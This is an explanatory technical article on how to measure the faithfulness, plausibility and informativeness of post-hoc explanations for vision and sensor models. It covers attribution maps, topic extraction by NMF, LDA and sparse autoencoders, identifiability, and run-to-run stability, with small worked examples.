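# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations for vision and sensor-based perception models

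## What it means for an explanation to be faithful and informative

A perception model is a trained neural network that turns images or sensor readings into labels, detections or estimates. Such models can find pedestrians in a camera frame, recognise people by their gait, or estimate age from a photograph of a face. Training sets millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network labelled one picture "ambulance" and the next "van". A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced afterwards without changing the model.

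People act on these explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who uses one to find the spurious feature behind a wrong prediction. If the explanation misdescribes the model, the clinician trusts the model on the wrong grounds and the developer fixes the wrong problem.

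### The model in two parts

A neural network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input, so an analyst can split it at any layer and treat the two parts separately. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call the part up to the split g and the part after it f, so the output for an input x is f(g(x)). The feature extractor, g, returns an embedding, which is a vector of internal feature values. For an image, it often returns a grid of embeddings, one for each patch, and many networks then average the grid into a single embedding.

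The remainder, f, outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Explanations often target the logit because, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

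When the cut comes just before the last layer, f is usually a single linear layer. The logit for class i is then a weighted sum of the feature values hₖ plus a constant:

yᵢ = bᵢ + Σₖ wᵢₖ hₖ

Each product wᵢₖhₖ is exactly what feature k contributed to output i. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies an attribution method to a model of human walking, cites this transparency as a main reason scientists use linear models so widely. A deep network is less transparent because its feature values mean nothing to a person and the path from pixels to features, g, is far from linear. Attribution maps address the path but leave the features unnamed, while topic explanations try to give the features a meaning.

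### Attribution maps and topic explanations

An attribution map is a heatmap that gives each pixel, point or time step an importance score. The simplest kind, used by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, scores each pixel by the size of its gradient, which is how steeply the logit changes when that pixel changes slightly. Gradients can miss an input's importance where the function has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although that input is responsible for the whole output.

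Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last layer that still has a spatial grid. It weights each feature by its average gradient, adds the weighted features cell by cell and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the image networks VGG and AlexNet.

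*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, keeping the total constant down to the pixels. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which greys out random sets of superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), records the model's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. The linear model's weights serve as importance scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores a feature by the average change in the expected output when that feature becomes known,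 taken over every order in which the features could become known.

All of these methods produce similar-looking pictures that often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces an absent feature, which baseline the method starts from and what quantity the backward pass conserves. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions.

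Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it limits the output. Shapley values give each number half.

It can also be unclear which question a saliency map is meant to answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". If the last layer is linear, the first answer depends on the husky weights, and the second depends on the husky weights minus the shih-tzu weights. A "fur" feature that raises both logits equally therefore counts towards the first answer but cancels out of the second.

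Even a good heatmap shows only where the evidence lies, not what the model detected there, which could be the colour of a car door, its shape, or the lettering on it. Topic explanations aim to provide this missing information. A topic, which most papers call a concept, is a recurring pattern in embeddings, found without labels. An analyst collects embeddings from many images and runs an algorithm that expresses them in terms of a small number of patterns, each typically a direction in the space of feature values. The analyst can then name a direction, perhaps "wheel" or "window", by looking at the patches where it is strongest. The explanation for a new input consists of topic activations, which measure how strongly each topic is present, and an importance score for each topic and class.

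Both families explain a model that already exists. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts a list of human-readable properties and then computes the label from that list. Kumar and Ahuja hold that this approach removes the need to check faithfulness, but that such models often perform worse than unconstrained ones.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is more skeptical and argues that the claim "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other. Its warning example is attention, a mechanism in language models that researchers first took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt. The two positions are still close. If a model computes its logit by adding up the displayed quantities, the sum is faithful by construction, but each quantity may not be what its name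 suggests. *FaCT* (2025), which presents an image model with built-in topics, acknowledges that its topics account for every logit but that this does not guarantee a person can interpret them.

### Faithful, plausible, informative

The vocabulary for judging explanations comes largely from Jacovi and Goldberg, who wrote about language systems. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a perception model, that process is the computation that produced the output. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend,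 along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasons.

Informativeness concerns the reader: how much does the explanation let someone correctly infer about the model that they could not infer without it?

The three can differ widely. Suppose a car's camera system labels vehicles, and its "ambulance" logit depends almost entirely on blue patches at roof height and not at all on lettering or stripes.

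An engineer could explain an output by listing all 2,048 products of feature value and weight in the last layer, plus the layer's bias term. These numbers add up exactly to the logit, so the list is a perfectly faithful account of that layer. But it doesn't convince readers or let them predict how the system will treat the next vehicle.

A second engineer runs a separate program that finds the word "AMBULANCE" and highlights it in red. People like this map, but it has nothing to do with the system's computation. A reader who believes it will wrongly expect the system to ignore a delivery van with a blue roof box.

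A third engineer has found by testing which images the system would mislabel at dusk. Her program highlights a random patch of sky in those images and a random patch of road in all the others. The highlighted regions had no influence on the output, and they look absurd. Yet a reader who learns the code can tell whether the system would mislabel an image at dusk, which they could not tell from the photograph alone. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a similar device for text, with heatmaps that highlighted sensible words when the model was right and punctuation when it was wrong. Every score in those heatmaps was arbitrary, but users would make better decisions with them.

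*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) cites image captions as explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because a captioning program has no access to the classifier's decision process. The paper's own ratings only partly support calling the captions plausible. Its ten raters scored them 4.2 out of 5 for fluency and 4.3 for ease of understanding, but only 2.1 for being convincing, so fluent text is evidently not always persuasive.

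*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies explanation-guided learning, in which attribution maps help guide the training of an image classifier, using data with deliberately planted shortcuts. Models that relied less on the shortcuts did not necessarily have more plausible maps, or vice versa, and the more robust models did not necessarily score higher on a perturbation-based test of faithfulness. These properties therefore have to be measured separately.

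For plausibility, asking people is enough. Informativeness takes an experiment in which a reader, or a program standing in for one, predicts what the model will do. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) scores an explanation by the gain over the bare input:

gain = [correct with input and explanation] − [correct with input alone]

Each bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The subtraction matters because many outputs are easy to guess from the image.

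Explanations can also leak, meaning they give away the answer. In two collections of explanations that people had written for language tasks, an estimated 85% and 97% leaked the label. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) proposes a different measure, the mutual information between explanation and output, which is how much uncertainty about the output the explanation removes. Leakage is a serious problem for this measure because an explanation such as "the model said ambulance" removes all of the uncertainty without explaining anything about the model.

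A leaked label is a much less serious problem when the task is to predict the model's output for a changed input, because the label may no longer hold. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal with distinguishing this task, called counterfactual simulation, from forward simulation, which is predicting the output from the input and its explanation. Hase and Bansal's experiments with text and tabular data, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), also bear on plausibility, because people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them simulate the model.

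### Faithfulness as a distance

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness must be measured by calculation, without human judgement. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary".

The starting point is an idea that Lundberg and Lee put in general form: any explanation of a prediction is itself a model, a simpler one that approximates the original. Kumar and Ahuja turn it into a definition. Let E(x) be the explanation for input x. Let s be a surrogate, a rule that computes a predicted output from the explanation, and let d be a measure of distance between two outputs. Over N test inputs, the unfaithfulness of the explanation is

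(1/N) Σₙ d( f(g(xₙ)), s(E(xₙ)) )

This measure is the average distance between the model's output and the output the explanation implies. Kumar and Ahuja write it as an integral over all possible inputs, which becomes this average on a finite test set. Zero means the explanation is completely faithful, and larger values mean it is less faithful.

Suppose two explanations of the ambulance system use the topics "blue at roof height" and "white bodywork". In each, the surrogate multiplies each topic's activation by its importance score and adds the results. Explanation A gives blue an importance of 6 and white 1. Explanation B swaps these scores.

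| Image | Model's logit | Blue activation | White activation | Surrogate output, A | Surrogate output, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 7.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| White van with blue roof box | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Plain white van | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Average distance | | | | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The two are hard to tell apart on the ambulance alone, where their errors are 0.8 and 1.3. B's error becomes clear on the plain white van, the only image with white bodywork and no blue. The result of the comparison therefore depends on which inputs go into the average.

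A sufficiently complex surrogate s could make good predictions even from a poor explanation, which would make the explanation seem better than it is. Kumar and Ahuja therefore want s to be as simple as possible, since it represents the reasoning a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the output.

Almost no explanation that a person could read can score zero. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that an explanation can hardly be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They settled for local fidelity, which means that the explanation closely matches the model's behaviour near one input. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness instead of judging it as yes or no. The grades might differ between tasks, or between regions of the input space within one task. A distance provides such grades directly.

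A harder objection is that faithfulness concerns the model's computation, while the formula compares only outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that evaluations of this sort rest on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument about language models: if two mechanisms always give the same output in the tests, the criterion rates them as equally faithful, even when the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Suppose every ambulance in the test set has a siren housing beside its blue lights, and no other vehicle has either. An explanation that attributes the classification to the housing will then score as well as one that attributes it to the lights. The objection seems right, but a large distance still shows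 that something is wrong with the explanation (or with the surrogate), while a small one shows only that the test inputs did not reveal a fault.

The obvious way to separate the effect of the lights from that of the housing is to alter the input or the model, and some definitions of faithfulness are based on such interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. The second condition is there because a network's response to an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in its training, may mean little.

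Shanklin and colleagues compared several faithfulness criteria for attribution maps and selected features, and proved that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Calling an explanation faithful is therefore largely uninformative unless the measure is named. In their analysis, each criterion specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle these choices, so they expect several legitimate measures to coexist and want the choice among them justified by the intended use.

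### From features to a reader

A topic explanation involves four steps. An algorithm groups the model's features into topics, a scoring method relates the topics to the output, a localisation method maps them to places in the input, and a person reads the result and draws conclusions about the model. Faithfulness, as defined above, applies to the first three steps, and informativeness applies to the last. A fault in any step can go unnoticed when the others are done well.

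Each kind of fault has a different observable effect. If the grouping has missed something the model uses, outputs recomputed from the topics will differ from the model's real outputs. If the importance scores are wrong, removing a high-scoring topic will barely change the logit. If the localisation is wrong, covering the highlighted region will not change the topic's activation. If people misread the explanation, they will predict the model's behaviour on new inputs no better than people who never saw it.

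## Learning topics from a model's features without labels

A search for topics starts from a table of embeddings, A, with one row for each image or patch and one column for each feature. Most methods approximate the table by a product:

A ≈ Z D

Each row of D is a topic, written as a pattern of feature values. Each row of Z holds the topic activations of one image or patch. An embedding is roughly a sum of topics, each multiplied by its activation.

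Signal-processing researchers call this dictionary learning, and *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats the search for topics as a case of it. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write several popular methods as the same task of minimising ‖A − ZD‖², the sum of squared differences between the real embeddings (A) and the rebuilt ones (ZD). The methods differ in the restrictions they put on Z and D. None of them needs topic labels, and the quantity they minimise does not include the model's output.

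### Topic models on visual words

The term "topic" comes from text analysis, where a topic model explains the words in a document by the mixture of themes in it. Images contain no words, so researchers construct "visual words" from image features. *From visual words to a visual grammar* (Foncubierta-Rodríguez, Müller and Depeursinge, 2017) describes a procedure in which a program computes a feature vector for each small region of each image, and a clustering algorithm, usually k-means, groups the vectors. K-means places k centres, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its vectors. Each cluster counts as one visual word, and an image is represented by how often each word occurs in it, regardless of where.

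Visual words are crude. A large vocabulary splits one visual pattern into several words, while a small one merges different patterns into the same word. Probabilistic latent semantic analysis (pLSA) helps by grouping words that tend to occur in the same images. It models the probability of word w in image I as

P(w | I) = Σ_z P(w | z) P(z | I)

where z runs over the topics. The word counts go in, and the algorithm looks for the probabilities that make those counts most likely. It alternates between two steps. For each word in each image, it estimates how probable it is that each topic produced the word. It then shares out the counts according to those estimates and recomputes the probabilities on the right-hand side. Two tables come out, one giving the typical words of each topic and the other the mixture of topics in each image. Foncubierta-Rodríguez and colleagues cite earlier work that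 used such topics to discard up to 92% of the visual words with no significant loss of classification accuracy.

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which dates from 2003, adds an account of where the mixtures come from. It assumes that each document, or image, arises as follows:

1. Draw the topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of proportions that add up to 1.
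2. Draw the number of words, N, from a Poisson distribution.
3. For each of the N words, draw a topic according to θ, then draw a word from that topic's own distribution over the vocabulary.

Fitting a topic model means estimating the topics and proportions that probably produced the observed words. With suitable settings, the Dirichlet distribution gives higher probability to images that contain only a few topics, which pLSA does not do. Both methods need only counts, so researchers have also fitted topic models to robot and activity data.

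Visual words are built from features of image regions, which need not come from a trained model. In *Categorical Mixture Models on VGGNet activations*, Billings (2017) instead ran LDA on features from the trained image classifier VGG-16. Each feature of a convolutional layer served as a word, and a photo contained that word if the feature's value exceeded a threshold. Billings fit four topics to about 16,000 restaurant photos without giving LDA their labels. One topic contained 5,095 photos labeled as food and only 52 others. Another consisted almost entirely of interiors and exteriors. A third included 552 of the 566 photos of drinks, but also 1,703 of food.

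The result depended heavily on the threshold. A value of 100 gave distinct topics, 50 or 10 gave vaguer ones, and 0 gave nothing usable. Two topics were about food, and Billings could not tell how they differed without looking at sample photos, because the topics' "words" were unnamed features.

### Clustering segments of images

ACE, from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), produces topics that a person can look at directly. It takes images of a single class and cuts each one into segments at several resolutions. It enlarges every segment to the size the model expects, fills the space around it with a baseline value such as grey, and records its embedding at a chosen layer. K-means then clusters the embeddings, and a clean-up step removes clusters that look like outliers, such as those that come from only one image. The result for each class is a set of clusters, each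 with example segments that show what its members have in common.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022) is an interactive tool built on ACE. By default, it samples 50 images per class, cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and sorts the resulting segments (up to 7,250) into 10 topics.

In the notation above, k-means minimises ‖A − ZD‖² with each row of Z restricted to a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each segment therefore belongs entirely to one topic, even if it shows both a wheel and a window or lies far from the cluster's centre. The clean-up step loses further information, and a segment surrounded by grey may be off-distribution. According to the ACE paper, the method can find only topics that appear as groups of pixels, so it may miss more abstract ones.

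### Non-negative factors

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replace clustering with a factorization that allows mixtures. Their method, ICE, needs no segments. It runs images of one class through the model and takes the grid of embeddings from the last convolutional layer, with one row of the table V for each grid cell. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then solves

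V = S P + U, minimising the size of U, with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

P contains the topics, S contains their activations in each cell, and U is the residual left after reconstruction from the topics. For a new image, ICE keeps P fixed and solves only for S.

The restriction to non-negative numbers suits layers whose features are never negative, such as any layer that ends by setting negative values to zero. It also makes each embedding a sum of topics in which no topic can cancel another.

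*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, applies the same factorization to different inputs. It takes random crops from the images and averages the grid of embeddings for each crop. Crops avoid the grey surroundings of ACE's segments, and many models are trained on crops. CRAFT also selects images by the class the model predicted, even when the prediction was wrong, because the aim is to understand the model rather than the people who labelled the data. For the class "chain saw", it found topics that looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks, and ranked them by their influence on the output.

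Some topics are hard to interpret because late layers blend several patterns together. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which such a topic is most active, goes back to an earlier layer, and factorizes again. The topic may then separate into more recognisable parts. The analyst still chooses the number of topics.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variance as possible, and it allows negative values. They rebuilt the features of ResNet50, an image classifier, from the topics each method found and passed them through the rest of the network. PCA preserved the outputs best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. With 30 or more topics, the accuracy loss for PCA and NMF was between 2% and 5%. People found the NMF topics easiest to interpret, which is the main reason to use NMF even though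 it preserves the outputs slightly less well than PCA.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rebuild embeddings from a few active topics out of a large set. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out the standard form. For an embedding h, an encoder computes topic activations z and a decoder computes a rebuilt embedding ĥ:

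z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function φ keeps the activations non-negative and makes many of them zero. The columns of W_dec are the topics. In the original version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + γ Σₖ zₖ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and γ sets its weight. TopK, a popular alternative, drops this penalty and keeps only the K largest activations for each embedding.

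NMF typically uses fewer topics than there are features, while an autoencoder usually uses several times more. Fel, Lubana and colleagues used five times as many topics as features by default for DINOv2, an image model trained without labels that produces 768 features per patch. They trained the autoencoder on 50 passes through the ImageNet photo collection, each supplying over 250 million patches. The autoencoder can handle this much data because it learns from small batches. In a comparison using 2,000 topics, a TopK autoencoder reproduced 89.5% of the variance in DINOv2's embeddings, while two variants of NMF reproduced 67.4% and 55.5%.

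### The autoencoder as a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, connect this method to LDA. They ask what account of how embeddings arise would make the autoencoder's loss the right thing to minimise. Their continuous topic model follows LDA's steps but replaces words with vectors:

1. Draw topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the number of contributions, N, from a Poisson distribution.
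3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to θ. Draw a direction from a Gaussian distribution centred on that topic's mean direction μₖ, and a strength from a Gamma distribution, which yields only positive numbers. Multiply the direction by the strength.
4. Add up all the contributions, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The sum is the embedding h.

Three assumptions turn this model into an autoencoder. First, an embedding consists of many tiny contributions. Their expected number goes to infinity as the Gamma distribution's shape parameter goes to zero, and the product of the two approaches a constant, κ. Second, directions within a topic do not vary, so every contribution from topic k points along μₖ. Third, the total strengths of different topics are independent given θ.

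All contributions from a topic can now be added together. If s is the total strength across topics, topic k has activation aₖ = sθₖ, and the embedding is

h = Σₖ aₖ μₖ + noise

The derivation then looks for the most probable activations given h, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate. Because the noise is Gaussian, the negative logarithm of the probability of h is the squared reconstruction error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The prior probabilities of s and θ supply the rest. Setting κ = 1 gives s an exponential distribution, whose negative logarithm is βs plus a constant, where β is the rate parameter of the Gamma distribution. Setting all the Dirichlet parameters to 1 makes every mixture θ equally probable, so θ adds nothing. Since the proportions sum to 1, s is simply the sum of the activations. The quantity to minimise is therefore

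‖h − Σₖ aₖ μₖ‖² / (2σ²) + β Σₖ aₖ

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the autoencoder's loss, with γ = 2σ²β. The decoder's constant term doesn't affect the argument. The penalty on activation is therefore higher when the embeddings are noisier. Girrbach and Akata give a similar derivation for TopK, in which they replace the assumption of many small contributions with a fixed limit on the number of active topics.

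The weakest step in the argument is assuming a large κ to equate the proportions realised in an embedding with θ, because the familiar loss appears only when κ = 1. The result is best read as showing which assumptions suit the loss, not as proof that a vision model's embeddings arise this way.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that autoencoder features are "thematic components rather than steerable directions". Steering means strengthening or suppressing a topic inside a model to change its behaviour, and they cite several studies in which autoencoder features did this poorly. Their interpretation explains those failures, because the loss favours topics that recur in embeddings, whatever later layers do with them. Some topics may still work for steering, since the rest of the network may well use a recurring pattern, but only an intervention can show whether it does.

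The approach works fairly well for surveying image collections. Girrbach and Akata trained autoencoders on embeddings of three image datasets, linked each feature to words from automatically written captions, and merged the features into between 50 and 500 topics. A language model rated the coherence of each topic's top words at about 85 out of 100 whatever the number of topics, higher than for eight other topic models. The results were weaker when the language model had to pick out an unrelated word mixed in with five of a topic's words. It succeeded 43% of the time with 50 topics and 37% with 500, compared with 17% for guessing.

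Across four large collections, the method showed that ImageNet has more plants and animals, and fewer people interacting, than collections gathered from the web. However, the words in a topic's label come from the captions, so they describe the images where the topic is active, not necessarily what the embedding model detected. Girrbach and Akata also warn that a strongly active topic is not always important.

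### What reconstruction can miss

Topics can reconstruct a model's features exactly without explaining its output faithfully, as a small example shows. Suppose a model describes each patch by three feature values, or channels, and NMF is applied to the patches [2, 0, 2], [0, 3, 0] and [2, 3, 2]. Two topics, [1, 0, 1] and [0, 1, 0], reconstruct all three exactly. Suppose the classifier's output is channel 1 minus channel 3.

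| Patch | Activation of [1, 0, 1] | Activation of [0, 1, 0] | Rebuilt patch | Real output | Output from rebuilt patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 0, 2] | 2 | 0 | [2, 0, 2] | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 3, 0] | 0 | 3 | [0, 3, 0] | 0 | 0 |
| [2, 3, 2] | 2 | 3 | [2, 3, 2] | 0 | 0 |
| [2, 0, 1] (new) | 1.5 | 0 | [1.5, 0, 1.5] | 1 | 0 |

The best approximation to the new patch is 1.5 times the first topic, which leaves a residual of [0.5, 0, −0.5]. The squared length is 0.5 for the residual and 5 for the patch, so the reconstruction loses only 10% of the patch's squared length. However, the classifier's output falls to zero when the reconstruction replaces the patch.

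In the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for a linear last layer, the output is the sum of what the classifier computes from the topics, what it computes from the residual, and a constant. Here the topics contribute 0 and the residual contributes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Neither topic affects the output, so no importance score for the two topics could repair the explanation.

For a linear classifier, reconstruction error does limit the output error, which is at most the length of the weight vector times the length of the residual. In the example, that limit is √2 × √0.5 = 1, and the actual error reaches it. If the classifier's weights were ten times larger, the same reconstruction could produce an error of 10. Only a perfect reconstruction guarantees a correct output. Completeness-aware methods address this by also optimising the model's accuracy.

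Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested how closely topics match the directions that real classifiers use. For each class, they found the topic most closely aligned with the classifier's weights, then averaged the alignment over classes. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and the two topics in the example would score 0. On ConvNeXt, an image classifier, TopK autoencoders scored about 0.17 with either 512 or 32,000 topics. On ResNet50 they scored between 0.23 and 0.33. These low scores suggest a problem, but less strongly than the example does, because several topics can together reproduce a direction that no single topic matches.

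### When the right topics can be found

More than one set of topics may reconstruct the same patches perfectly. Suppose the only patches were [2, 3, 2] and [2, 1, 2]. The topics [1, 0, 1] and [0, 1, 0] rebuild them exactly, but so do the two patches themselves, used as topics. Both solutions are non-negative, but the first describes the patches as mixtures of two parts and the second describes them as two unrelated patterns.

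In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to give each underlying factor of the data, such as shape or colour, a separate feature. They proved that this is impossible without labels unless the method makes assumptions about both the model and the data. In their experiments, even when some of the trained models had separated the factors well, there seemed to be no way to tell which ones without labels.

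Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out which assumptions are enough to identify topics in an existing model. They begin with a real misclassification, in which ResNet50 labelled a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most jack-o'-lanterns in the training data have dark backgrounds, and the model had learned to associate darkness with that label. An explanation can reveal this only if it separates "dark" from "jack-o'-lantern", even though the two usually occur together.

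In their setup, a few true components, such as wing colour and beak length, generate each image, and the embedding is an invertible linear mixture of those components. A method identifies the components if its topics are certain to match them, apart from their order and scale. Leemann and colleagues give conditions for four methods:

| Method | What must be true of the components |
|---|---|
| PCA | They are uncorrelated, have different variances, and lie along perpendicular directions in the embedding |
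| Independent component analysis (ICA) | They are statistically independent, and at most one has a Gaussian distribution |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis | A small change in each component affects a separate set of pixels |
| Independent mechanism analysis | Small changes in different components alter the pixels in perpendicular ways, and the relative sizes of these effects vary between images |

The classical methods PCA and ICA fail when components are correlated, as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are. Leemann and colleagues introduced two mechanism methods that allow correlation. Both use the gradients of the topic activations with respect to the pixels. One searches for topics whose gradients fall on separate pixels, and the other for topics whose gradients are perpendicular. Both require that the model respond only to changes in the image that come from the true components.

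The theory's predictions held on artificial images that met its conditions exactly. On images of four bars, each affecting its own pixels, disjoint mechanism analysis recovered the components perfectly and independent mechanism analysis failed. On images of a single bar that changed in colour, width and position, the results were reversed.

Topics are much harder to recover from real classifiers. Leemann and colleagues trained a classifier on computer-generated scenes with six known components and scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its topics matched them. When the components were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65. When two were strongly correlated, disjoint mechanism analysis scored highest, at 0.44, followed by ICA at 0.41. On photographs of birds, whose true components are unknown, the new method found a topic that ran from black birds to white ones, and it generally matched human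 annotations better than PCA or ICA did. But Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy the conditions strictly.

Such a guarantee would also not ensure faithfulness, because it concerns the components that generated the images. A classifier may encode a bird's wing colour but never use it. The topic would then be real and correctly identified, but it would explain nothing about the output.

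### Disagreement between training runs

Without known components, a researcher can still check whether a method finds the same topics each time it is run. An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so two runs with different seeds can produce different topics from the same data. If they do, at least some of the topics reflect the run rather than the model being explained.

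Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured agreement by pairing the topics of two runs as favourably as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They made four runs of each method. The results for DINOv2 were:

| Method | Variance rebuilt | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
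| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder (learned thresholds) | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF (topics may have negative values) | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF (topics are averages of embeddings) | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The autoencoders that reconstructed the embeddings most accurately produced the least consistent topics across runs. In one run, the second most important topic for the class "rabbit" had no counterpart in another run, where the closest match had a similarity of 0.58. An engineer's explanation of the classifier would have depended on which of the two autoencoders they had trained.

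The last row of the table shows Fel, Lubana and colleagues' remedy, the archetypal autoencoder. Each of its topics must be a weighted average of real embeddings or, in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres that k-means finds among them. The relaxed version allows small departures from this rule and appears to combine the agreement of NMF with the accuracy of TopK.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found a flaw in this comparison. Every archetypal run started with its topics at the same k-means cluster centres, so the topics of any two runs were identical before training began, while the ordinary autoencoders started from different random topics. When they gave the archetypal version random starts too, in a test on the language model Pythia-160m, its runs converged more slowly than those of plain TopK. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between the topics of two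 runs was about 0.35 for the archetypal version and 0.17 for TopK.

Brzozowski and Chung also criticised the measure, because if all the embeddings lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, any topics built from them will look alike. Cluster centres from DINOv2 had an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, which fell to zero once they subtracted the mean embedding. This effect would favour the archetypal method, but the identical starting points are a more serious problem, because they mean the score of 0.927 is not evidence that the data alone lead separate runs to the same topics. The constraint may still be useful for other reasons. In the test of alignment with ConvNeXt's classifier, one relaxed archetypal autoencoder with 32,000 topics scored 0.56, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

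Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two autoencoders can have exactly the same topics and still explain the same input differently. For example, if the topics include [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 1], the embedding [1, 1] can be explained as the third topic alone or as the sum of the first two. Nelson and colleagues therefore count a method as stable only if it reproduces both the topics and the topic activations.

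On DINOv2, the TopK autoencoders had an average topic similarity of 0.836 between runs. Each patch had 40 active topics, and the overlap between two runs (the number of topics active in both, divided by the number active in either) averaged 0.519, which corresponds to about 27 shared topics out of 40. About a third of the topics identified in a patch therefore changed with the random seed.

Their remedy allows negative activations, so that one topic can cover a pattern and its opposite, and penalises topics that are too similar to others likely to appear with them. This raised the overlap to 0.585, or about 30 topics in 40. Adding a more powerful encoder gave the most accurate reconstruction but lowered the overlap to 0.356, or about 21 topics in 40. On artificial data, however, the same encoder had made the runs almost identical.

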